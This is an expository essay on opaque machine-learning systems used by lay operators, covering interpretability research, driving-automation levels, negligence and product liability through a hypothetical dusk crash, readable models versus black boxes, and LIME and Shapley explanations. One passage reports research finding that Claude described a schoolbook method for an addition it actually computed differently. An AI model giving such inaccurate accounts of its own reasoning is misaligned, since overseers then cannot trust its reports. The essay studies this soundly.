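# Opaque AI systems in the hands of lay operators: explanation, supervision and liability

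## Lay operators, opaque models and the law of harm

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote by hand, as in older software. Learned systems now steer cars, score loan applications and, as AI agents, carry out errands on a user's computer. Many of the people in charge of them are lay operators, who use or supervise a system without any training in how it works. Examples include a driver who lets the car steer itself down a motorway and a shop owner whose chatbot answers customers. Lay operators face opacity, which means that a person who operates a system, or is affected by it, cannot tell why it gave an output. When an output injures someone, a court has to decide who should have prevented the harm and who pays for it.

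### What a learned model is

A model is a mathematical function that contains adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The simplest kind multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A crude braking model might compute

score = (w₁ × speed) + (w₂ × closeness of the object ahead) + b

and brake whenever the score rises above zero. Training sets the values of w₁, w₂ and b. A computer runs the model on an example to which the engineers know the right answer, measures the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. With two inputs, anyone who can multiply can work out afterwards why the car braked.

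A neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots and most current driving systems, stacks this calculation in layers. Each unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum, applies a simple curve to it and passes the result to units in the next layer. In a car, the inputs are the brightness values of camera pixels, but a weight deep in the network links quantities that have no names. An engineer can print out every weight and still be unable to say why the car braked. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that its researchers design the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge. Each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and most seem to do several jobs at once. The researchers got further with small language models in which they forced nearly all the weights to zero. In these they could isolate the whole mechanism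 for one modest task, closing a string of computer code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Even in these small models, much of the computation remained unexplained.

Asking the model how it reached an answer does not settle the matter either, because its explanation can be wrong. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one estimating the sum roughly and the other computing its exact last digit. When they asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Tracing even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human effort and captured only a fraction of the computation.

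Training is also hard to follow. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of the finished model from the opacity of the training process. It compares training to complex systems in nature, where small differences at the start can lead to very different results. A company may therefore be unable to say why its training produced a particular network.

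### Three sources of opacity

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) restates three sources of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified in 2016. A company or state may keep the system secret, the person looking at it may not know how to read code, or the system may work at a scale and in a mathematical form that human reasoning cannot follow. These sources call for different remedies, and an explanation is the right one less often than its popularity suggests.

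When a model is opaque because its vendor keeps it secret, the remedy is disclosure. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is a fairly simple statistical model, and any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the vendor disclosed it. That would help the defendant's expert witness but do little for a lay operator, who could not understand what was disclosed. Facts about performance may serve her better, and a company can publish those however complex its model is. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think that people often overstate technical opacity for this reason. They list error rates, the way errors fall on different groups and the characteristics of the training data among the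 things a company can disclose. A driver can use the information that her car often misses stationary vehicles at dusk, for example.

Explanation helps most when the operator's problem is a lack of technical skill. An engineer who understands why a system behaves as it does can explain it in plain words, so the operator no longer needs to read code.

Scale is a harder problem than lack of skill, because it prevents engineers from understanding the model too. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that even people competent to understand a model in principle may find it has too many nodes and weights to examine, and that its developer may retrain it before they finish. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, goes further and describes a "deep" opacity that no expert could remove. Besold and Uckelman hold that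 explanations can address scale as well as lack of skill, but this seems too generous on scale. An explanation short enough for a layperson has to leave out almost the entire calculation, and they themselves note that researchers who reduce a network to a simpler model usually sacrifice accuracy for clarity. The operator receives an approximation and cannot check how good it is.

An approximate explanation may still be useful. By Besold and Uckelman's standard, a practical explanation must bear on what the person wants to know, enable her to act in a better-informed way, and be reasonably close to the truth. For a driver, "Low sun is blinding the camera" would meet that standard, but a map of the pixels that most influenced the last steering command probably would not, even if it were faithful to the model.

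### Operator, person affected, deploying company, maker

Opacity depends on the observer, so it matters who the parties are. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a learned system by role. When a bank uses such a system to judge loan applications, a clerk enters the data and reads the output, senior staff set the policy for acting on it, and the applicant is affected by the decision. With a route-planning app, the same person operates the app, chooses the route and is affected by the choice.

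Disputes about harm mostly involve four parties. The operator uses or supervises the system. The person affected bears the consequences, and may be a stranger who never agreed to anything, such as a pedestrian. The deploying company uses the system in its business, as the bank does. The maker builds the system or sells it under its own name. A private car usually has no deploying company, so the dispute is between the driver and the maker, which is one reason car crashes make clear test cases. Auditors, regulators and crash investigators, whom Tomsett and colleagues call examiners, come in from outside.

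### Who must watch the road?

Engineers and regulators sort driving systems into the six levels defined in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International. The table follows the summary in *Levels of Automation* by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The last column matters most for questions of blame.

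| Level | What the system does | Who must watch the road? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency interventions | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver |
| 3 | Drives within set limits | The system, but a human must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives within limited service areas | The system |
| 5 | Drives on all roads in all conditions | The system |

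The human's duty changes between Level 2, here called driver assistance, and Level 3, conditional automation. According to SAE's chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (SAE Update, 2022), a person using driver assistance is still driving, even with feet off the pedals and without steering, and "must constantly supervise". At Level 3 the human may look away but must respond to a takeover request, the system's demand that the human resume driving within a set time.

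An automation level describes how driving is divided between the car and the driver, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 car may go for months without a mistake, but its driver must still supervise it constantly. Opacity makes supervision harder because, as Wood and Rebera observe, users of an opaque system may not know what mistakes it could make.

### The law of harm, through one crash

Suppose Ruth, a florist, is driving home at dusk with driver assistance on. She looks down for four seconds to read a message. The car fails to slow for Paul, who is wheeling an unlit bicycle across a junction, and his injuries cost him $1 million in medical bills and lost wages. The maker tells drivers in the owner's manual to watch the road, but its advertisements show a smiling driver with folded arms. The car has no camera to check where the driver is looking.

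Paul's claim against Ruth is for negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. A reasonable driver does not read messages at a junction. The maker can also be negligent, for instance if it sold the system without testing it on cyclists in poor light.

Paul can also sue under product liability, the maker's duty to pay for harm that a defect causes. The court would then examine what was wrong with the car rather than how people behaved. A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, so every car of that model has it. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost; others ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Paul's lawyer would argue that a camera tracking the driver's eyes, with an alarm after two seconds, would have cost little and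 brought Ruth's attention back in time. That argument does not require anyone to explain why the network missed him.

Failure to warn is a separate claim, which applies when the maker knew, or should have known, of a danger that users would not see for themselves and did not tell them clearly enough. If the system often misses people crossing at dusk, a general instruction to stay alert may not be an adequate warning, particularly alongside those advertisements.

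Under strict product liability, Paul does not have to prove that the maker was careless, but he must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused his injury. When a court compares the design with reasonable alternatives, the inquiry looks much like a negligence inquiry.

Comparative fault divides the damages by percentage of blame. A jury might put 60% on Ruth, 30% on the maker and 10% on Paul for having no light. Ruth then owes $600,000, the maker owes $300,000 and Paul bears the remaining $100,000. Some places let the victim collect the full $900,000 from either defendant and leave the defendants to divide the cost between themselves. This matters a great deal when the driver is a florist who may be unable to pay and the maker is a large company. In 2025, a federal jury in Miami split the blame between driver and maker for a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida.

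These sums compensate Paul. Punitive damages are additional and meant to punish and deter, and American law generally reserves them for conduct much worse than a lapse. If an internal memo showed that managers knew the system missed cyclists at dusk and sold it anyway, the jury could order the maker to pay several million dollars more.

The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a civil case it normally falls on the person who sues, so Paul has to show that his version is more likely than not. With an opaque system, a good claim can fail because of this requirement. If he argues that the network was defective, he needs someone to show what went wrong inside it, and even the maker's engineers may not know. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) treats opacity as one of the most serious obstacles for victims who must prove causation, whether they allege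 fault or a defect. Legislators can move the burden, and the European Union's new product liability directive lets courts presume a defect in some cases of this kind.

### Three answers

People who want to protect both Ruth and Paul have proposed three quite different arrangements.

One option is to use only readable models, which are simple enough that a person can follow the whole calculation from input to output. They need no separate explanation, because a supervisor can check the system's actual reasoning. After a crash, an investigator can find the step that left Paul out, so ordinary rules of fault can determine who pays. The obvious worry is that readable models may perform worse. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes a split between researchers who think models lose accuracy as they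 become easier to understand and others who think this seldom happens in practice.

Another arrangement keeps the opaque model but gives the operator after-the-fact explanations, which a second method produces from outside the model. One such method, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single output to estimate which inputs mattered most. In return, the operator takes on a duty to supervise. If Ruth had the information and the controls but failed to act, she bears most of the liability. Drivers who use driver assistance already have this duty, usually with much less explanation. Wood and Rebera defend a similar view, that good judgement and a minimum of knowledge about the system make up for what the user cannot understand. Their main example is soldiers, who train for such judgement, but Ruth has had no comparable training.

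Under the remaining answer, the lay operator needs to understand very little. The maker tests the system and presents a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that it is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators do the checking, explanations go to engineers and investigators, and the maker is responsible for the harm. Britain has legislated for a version of this, described in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*, though many provisions were not yet in force in early 2026. While an authorised system is driving, the company behind it is responsible for how the car drives. The car's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Had Ruth's car been driving itself under such an authorisation, she could have read her message, and Paul could have claimed from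 the insurer without showing why the network failed to detect him.

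## The case for models people can read, and whether they cost accuracy

A rule that allowed only readable models would ban the neural networks in most current driving systems, so it needs strong reasons. The best-known case for such a rule is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has built prediction models for hospitals, courts and New York's electricity grid. She argues that where a decision deeply affects someone's life, a company should use a readable model instead of attaching explanations to an opaque one.

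### Why an explanation falls short

Rudin notes that an after-the-fact explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the imitation matched in every case, the company could use it instead of the original. An explanation of a model too complicated to read must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user cannot tell which.

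A simple model can match every output of an opaque one and still misrepresent how it produced them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending. Race helped to predict the scores, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that uses race can closely imitate one that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race beyond those correlations.

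Other explanations leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, and they look essentially the same even though one gives the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute".

This argument supports a weaker claim than the one in her paper's title. It shows that no simpler account of an opaque model can be complete. An incomplete account can still be true and useful, as "low sun is blinding the camera" would be for a driver. Explanations do harm when people cannot tell a good one from a bad one, and only experiments on people can show how often that happens.

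Some of Rudin's practical objections hold whatever the results of those experiments. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know about the omission, which they would see immediately in a five-line model.

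### Models that a person can work through by hand

The simplest readable model is a points score. Rudin gives one that estimates a released prisoner's risk of being arrested again within three years.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrests above a second, higher threshold | +1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
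| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

Take a man of 22 with two prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance. He gets one point for the number of arrests, one for the ordinance and one for his age, which makes three. A second table converts the total into a risk, and its figures follow the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − 1))

so one point means 50.0%, two points 73.1% and three points 88.1%. If the man can show that the ordinance arrest belongs to someone else's file, he can also show what the mistake did to him. Without that arrest he has only one, so he loses two points, and his estimated risk falls from 88.1% to 50.0%. At 41, with the same record, he would score one point.

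The score looks like something a probation officer might have written on a card, but an algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the items and the points from data. It looks for the whole-number points, between −10 and 10 for each possible item, that minimise

prediction error + λ × number of items used

The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. When the error is the share of cases that the model gets wrong, λ = 0.01 means that another item is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because even ten candidate items allow 21¹⁰ combinations, about 17 trillion, and the algorithm has to rule out most of them without trying them. Doctors have long made such scores by hand, and one of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months on a single score before using the software.

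A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction, called a leaf. A tree with few leaves is called sparse. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built a sparse tree to predict which borrowers would default, using credit histories released by the American credit-scoring company FICO. The tree has seven leaves, and therefore six questions, and it is right about 72% of the time. The computer took 8.1 seconds to find it.

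Decision trees have a reputation for mediocre accuracy. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, blames this on CART, a method from 1984 that picks one question at a time by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. Newer programs optimise the whole tree, and one of them produced the list of three rules that Rudin compares with COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar error rates.

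An additive model has the form

prediction = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a curve that turns one input into a contribution, and the model adds these contributions together. If every curve is a straight line, this is the weighted sum from the crude braking model described earlier. Letting the lines bend makes the model much more flexible. For instance, the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line can't represent.

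Suppose Ruth, the florist, applies for a loan, and the bank's additive model starts from a constant of −1.0. Her three late payments add 0.9 and her twelve-year-old bank account subtracts 0.4, for a total of −0.5. The formula 1 / (1 + e^0.5) converts that to a 38% risk of default. The loan officer can read from the late-payments curve what two late payments would have contributed.

Explainable boosting machines are additive models that build each curve from many small decision trees. People can read the finished curve on a chart without reading the trees. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, which are harder to understand. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues fitted an additive model with 11 inputs and no pair terms to the FICO data. It was right 72.3% of the time, about as often as the seven-leaf tree.

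### Many models, almost equally good

It may seem odd that six questions could do as well as a neural network with thousands of weights. Rudin explains it by what she and others call the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title in 2001 for a common situation in data analysis, where many different models fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set as

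R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is a family of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f* is the model in the family with the smallest error, and θ is a tolerance the analyst chooses. If the best tree gets 28% of cases wrong and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every tree that gets at most 29% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole family.

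A large Rashomon set probably contains some simple models. Models can be represented as points in a space where similar models lie close together. If every complicated model has a simple one within some distance δ, then a Rashomon set that contains a ball of radius δ must include a simple model, because the model at the ball's centre has a simple neighbour inside the ball. If the set contains several separate balls of that radius, it includes several simple models. The assumption that a simple model is always within δ is reasonable for trees, since a shallow tree can often approximate a deep one, but there is no such reason to believe it for a rule about a million camera pixels.

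The sets are often large because outcomes are noisy. Two borrowers may have identical files, but one falls ill and defaults, and no model can predict which one from the files. A very flexible model will fit the accidents of its training data and do worse on new borrowers, so the analyst has to simplify it, and a larger share of simpler models perform about equally well. Rudin and colleagues report proofs of this link between noise and large sets, but only for specific cases.

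Semenova and colleagues looked for a related pattern in 52 public datasets, using progressively deeper trees or more complex polynomials. In all 52, the training error of the best model first fell and then levelled off, while the Rashomon ratio shrank. This is encouraging for readable models, because extra complexity within one family of models soon stopped helping, but it does not compare the trees with a neural network.

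Noise also explains why a simple model can match an opaque model's accuracy and yet fail to imitate it. The opaque model's outputs contain no noise, because the same input always produces the same output. A simple copy must therefore reproduce every detail of the original's behaviour, including details that don't improve accuracy. Rudin and colleagues conclude that simplifying a finished model generally reduces fidelity, whereas training a simple model on the real outcomes often loses no accuracy. For credit or reoffending data, it may therefore be easier to replace the opaque model than to explain it.

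The many good models for a dataset also rely on different inputs. When Rudin, Zhong and colleagues scrambled the external risk estimate in the FICO data, the error measure rose by 18% for one opaque model but by 1% for a readable additive model. The reasons a rejected applicant receives from the additive model are the actual basis for its decision, but another equally accurate model would have produced different reasons and might have approved the loan. The bank chose between the models, and the readable model contains no record of why.

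### What readability costs in practice

Readable models seem to lose no accuracy on the FICO data. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues compared seven methods, whose average accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%. The most accurate was a readable model, a two-layer additive one, while an eight-layer neural network reached 72.2%. Scores varied by about two points between test samples, so the ranking means little. FICO released the data in 2018 for a competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. One team submitted a readable model instead and won a prize.

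Readable models do less well on other datasets. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) compared two familiar readable methods and a hybrid of their own with XGBoost, an opaque method that adds together the outputs of many decision trees. The scores below are macro F1, which reaches 1 for a perfect model and counts every category equally, however rare.

| Task | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost | Hybrid | Rules per decision in the hybrid |
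|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.700 | 19 |
| Customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.752 | 33 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.948 | 3 |
| Type of forest | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.878 | 115 |
| Hand gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.634 | 32 |

The better of the two readable methods trails XGBoost by 0.015 on both credit risk and customer churn, and by 0.19 on gestures. This fits the argument from noise fairly well. Whether a borrower will repay depends on things that have not happened yet, but a recorded gesture is already one gesture or another, and a flexible enough model can keep extracting detail from the recording. The table probably overstates how much accuracy readable models lose, since it includes neither explainable boosting machines nor the newer optimised trees.

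The hybrid is readable only in a loose sense. It is a neural network that splits its internal signals into separate features, and a second program looks for a short rule to describe each one. The average rule has two or three conditions and is easy to follow, but a person checking one forest classification would have to read about 115 rules, and the program could not always find a rule for every feature.

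The choice of readable method matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 real tabular datasets, which are arranged in rows and columns like a spreadsheet. For predicting a number, explainable boosting machines ranked first and plain linear models came near the bottom, so testing only a linear model is not a fair way to judge whether readability reduces accuracy. For choosing between two categories, explainable boosting machines kept a slight lead, but most of the other methods performed too similarly to rank clearly, and the characteristics of a dataset did not predict which method would do best. A company would have to try several readable methods before it could say that none was good enough.

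Billa and colleagues compared readable methods only with one another, so their results do not show whether readable models are less accurate than opaque ones. They found that optimised sparse trees took roughly a hundred times as long to train as ordinary trees. But each final training run was limited to five minutes, so the extra time is hardly a reason to prefer an opaque model for decisions about bail or credit.

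*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) measures how much accuracy is lost by using a readable system where mistakes are grave. The system helps decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal order of offers to patients. It was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost, or about one more wrong decision in every 70. About two-thirds of the loss came from the 14.2% of test cases in which only one of the system's readable models would certify the kidney. These cases were harder for every model, including XGBoost. A hospital could let the readable system handle the clear cases and have its doctors review the rest.

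Some researchers have tried to keep the power of a large neural network and make only its last step readable. They start from tabular foundation models, networks that learn from huge numbers of artificial tables and can then make predictions from a new table without further training. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the final layers of one such network with a weighted average:

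prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each y is the known outcome of a past case, 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, and each weight w reflects how similar that case is to the new one. Over 55 datasets, the three versions averaged between 82.79% and 82.88% accuracy. An opaque counterpart with the same training reached 82.91%, so the largest gap was 0.12 percentage points.

That loss of accuracy is very small, but the models are still not fully readable. In the accurate versions, the weight spreads over the equivalent of 12% to 29% of the past cases. For a bank with 10,000 old loans, that is 1,200 to 2,900 files, more than any loan officer will open. With only the five nearest cases, average accuracy drops to 81.3%, about 1.6 points below the opaque counterpart. Even then, the network determines which cases count as similar by a calculation that nobody can follow, so Ruth could learn which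 five borrowers she resembled but not why.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents a different method with the same limit. The method calculates a new weighted sum for every case, so an applicant can see exactly what each of her details contributed. Across 386 evaluations, it trailed the opaque network it relies on by 1.1 points and beat CatBoost, another strong opaque method, in 266. However, the network still selects the past cases used to calculate the weights, and the visible contributions do not explain that selection.

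For tabular data with noisy outcomes, then, a good readable model loses at most a point or two of accuracy, and Rudin is right that people have exaggerated the loss. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions no company should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal so that the deployer would have to show that no readable model of similar accuracy exists. What this rule forbids depends on how close "similar" has to be, which is what the tolerance θ sets. A regulator would allow an opaque model for the kidneys if θ were half a point, but forbid it if θ were two points.

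Benchmarks may also miss part of the value of a readable model. When Rudin's team tried to predict failures in New York's electricity grid from records dating back to the nineteenth century, their methods differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how the records had been produced. Rudin also proposes a weaker rule, under which a company that introduces an opaque model must report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This rule looks easier to defend, since it requires no official definition of "similar" and still forces the company to try readable models.

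### Images, language and driving

Rudin acknowledges that the argument from noise does not apply to every problem. In a noisy problem, identical inputs can lead to different outcomes, whereas a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. She accepts that enormously complex neural networks dominate problems of this second kind, in which she includes vision and language. The usual kind of simplicity does not help with images either, because a rule with only five inputs would use only five pixels, too few to reveal a cyclist.

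Rudin suggested another kind of readability for images, based on how a birdwatcher might justify an identification. Her colleagues built a network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. It labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows, and these comparisons determine the output. The networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones the researchers derived them from. But the similarity scores come from a neural network with many layers, so a person who inspects the comparisons may still not be able to say why the network rated two throats as alike.

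Language models are no easier to read, as OpenAI found when it tried to trace their mechanisms. Training them to give answers that people can check also makes them less accurate.

Driving combines both kinds of problem. A good enough detector could correctly identify a man wheeling a bicycle across the junction every time, but whether he will stop halfway is uncertain. Engineers could therefore apply a readable rule to the output of an opaque detector, such as "brake if the car would reach any detected object within two seconds". After Ruth's crash, an investigator could then use the logs to establish that the rule worked and that the detector never reported Paul. That would help to locate the fault, but the fault would be in the part that nobody can read. No known model that a person can follow in full detects people from camera images, or drives a car, with accuracy comparable to that of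 opaque models.

Her proposed rule would not apply to Ruth's car, since it covers only cases where an equally good readable model exists. Rudin and colleagues also make an exception where building one is impractical. The case for readable models is strong for the loan officer and the parole board but offers very little to the driver.

### Readable to whom?

Researchers usually measure readability by counting a model's parts. Billa and colleagues count the terms in an equation or the nodes in a tree, because human judgements are hard to standardise across different types of model. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once. Counts like these suit the analyst who builds the model. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) complain that most explanation methods are designed for generic goals rather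 than particular users, and set out to define who needs an explanation in each kind of policy decision and what it should achieve. The same questions apply to readable models. An analyst may want to find a suspicious bend in a curve, while a clerk wants to know whether to trust one output.

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues compared readable and opaque models on policy problems and measured how well people working with the models understood them. The readable models had no clear advantage, and the opaque ones could be just as explainable. The researchers also found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They suggest that readable models have their own weaknesses as explanations, and that extra information about a model may confuse people, who then do worse on tasks with measurable results. In a separate experiment, clearer models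 did not help people to spot errors.

This undermines the inference that users will understand a model because its calculation is short, though it does not refute the claim that a readable model shows the actual basis for its output. A clerk can add up the five lines of the reoffending score without knowing whether an arrest under a local ordinance deserves a point. She would need the data and some statistical training to judge that, which a lay operator lacks.

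She does know the case in front of her. She can notice that someone has typed the wrong age, or that the score leaves out a fact she considers important, and with a short readable model she can work out what difference the correction makes. These are advantages over an opaque model, but they take a few minutes to use. Ruth does not have those minutes when she approaches a junction at 50 kilometres an hour, covering about 14 metres every second.

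## The case for an informed human supervisor

Where no readable model performs well enough, a company can keep the accurate opaque model, explain its outputs to the operator, let her overrule them, and hold her responsible for the result. The case for this arrangement looks strongest in office work. Suppose a bank's neural network recommends refusing a loan, and the software shows the loan officer that three late payments weighed most heavily. She phones the applicant, learns that one of the three was the bank's own mistake, and approves the loan. The bank keeps the network's accuracy on ordinary files, and the officer catches an error in the applicant's file that better training of the network would not have removed.

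### Why the operator should answer for the result

The operator is on the scene and can notice things the system has no data about, such as a school letting out around the corner. Her attention also multiplies the system's reliability:

chance of an uncorrected error = chance that the system errs × chance that the operator misses the error

Suppose Ruth's car fails to detect one cyclist in 1,000, and she overlooks one in 20 of those. Then both miss only one cyclist in 20,000. But poor light at dusk makes it harder for both the camera and the driver to see. If Ruth overlooks half of the cyclists that the car misses, the figure rises to one in 2,000. Information about the system can make the two kinds of error coincide less often, since a driver who knows that low sun blinds the camera can look harder when the sun is low.

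The operator also has the last chance to prevent harm. The engineers finished their work months before the trip, but Ruth could still brake during it. Tesla has made a similar argument that the driver alone was to blame for the Key Largo crash. However, acting last doesn't make someone solely responsible. American courts once let a careless victim recover in full from a defendant who had the "last clear chance" to avoid the accident. Most states dropped that rule when they moved to comparative fault, which lets a jury consider both the earlier and later mistakes.

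Another argument rests on consent. Ruth chose to switch the system on, and the manual told her to watch the road, so it seems fair to hold her to a duty she accepted in return for an easier drive. This argument concerns how Ruth and the maker should share the loss, and it can't be used against Paul, who agreed to nothing. It also depends on how well Ruth understood what she was agreeing to, and an advertisement showing folded arms makes that duty harder to understand.

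The remaining reason is about incentives. If the maker paid for every crash, Ruth could read her messages without having to pay for a crash that resulted, a problem economists call moral hazard. The effect on drivers is probably modest, because a careless driver may be hurt in the crash and her insurer already pays most of the damages. It matters more for a loan officer, whose mistakes harm other people. Makers likewise have less reason to spend money on testing if their customers pay for the failures.

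All of this assumes that the operator can tell when something is wrong and has the power and time to act. A bank that disciplines officers for overruling the network has taken away that power, regardless of its written policy. Explanations are meant to help operators recognize errors, so effective supervision depends heavily on what those explanations contain.

### LIME and the neighbourhood of one decision

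Suppose the bank's network puts Ruth's risk of default at 40%, and the bank refuses anyone above 30%. LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", starts by inventing hundreds of applicants who differ slightly from Ruth. It runs the network on each of them and records the output. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these results, choosing the weights that minimise

sum of [ closeness to Ruth × (network's output − simple model's output)² ] + penalty for complexity

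The weights of the simple model are the explanation. LIME doesn't use the network's internals, so it works on any model that a computer can run.

The explanation depends on how close "close" is. Imagine that LIME changes only Ruth's number of late payments and the network responds like this:

| Late payments | 1 | 2 | 3 (Ruth) | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 20% | 22% | 40% | 58% | 60% |

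If LIME uses only the cases with two, three and four late payments, and counts them equally, it reports that each late payment adds 18 percentage points. If it counts all five cases equally, it reports 11.6 points. Each line fits its cases as well as a straight line can, and nothing in the network determines which range is right. The steeper line predicts well how one more or one fewer late payment would change Ruth's estimate. But it fails badly further from her case, predicting a risk of minus 14% for an applicant with no late payments.

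LIME therefore gives the officer a reasonable idea of what mattered near this one decision, but doesn't show how the network works as a whole. Because the software picks its imaginary applicants at random, a second run may produce somewhat different weights. Garouani and colleagues add that researchers have no agreed way to measure which of two explanation methods is more useful for a given purpose, and that tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, can produce a misleading explanation.

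### Shapley values

In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. A popular explanation tool called SHAP treats the inputs to a model as the team and the output as the winnings. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. There are n inputs in total and |S| inputs in the set. v(S) is the model's average output when the method reveals only the inputs in S, so the last bracket measures how much that average changes when the method also reveals i. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1). The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

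For example, a network might have two inputs, late payments and debt. The average applicant has a risk of 20%. Ruth's late payments alone would put the estimate at 30%, her debt alone would put it at 25%, and the two together put it at 40%. The inputs can be added in two orders, and each order counts for half.

| Order of revealing the inputs | Late payments add | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, then debt | 10 points | 10 points |
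| Debt, then late payments | 15 points | 5 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 12.5 points | 7.5 points |

The shares add up to 20 points, exactly the gap between Ruth's score and the average applicant's. Shapley values always add up in this way, which LIME does not guarantee, so they are attractive to a bank that has to account for a whole score.

Shapley values are easy to misread, though. The Shapley value for Ruth's late payments compares her with the average applicant and spreads the joint effect of her debt and her late payments over both, so it doesn't show what would happen if she changed something. One fewer late payment would cut her risk by 18 points, from 40% to 22%. A loan officer who misread the Shapley value might expect a cut of only about four points, or suppose that her risk would fall by 12.5 points if she had no late payments at all.

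The averages can also include applicants who could not exist. A network cannot run with a blank input, so the usual method replaces a hidden value with values from other applicants. When it hides the age of a 19-year-old's bank account, it may substitute 30 years, and the explanation then depends partly on how the network treats a kind of case that was absent from its training data.

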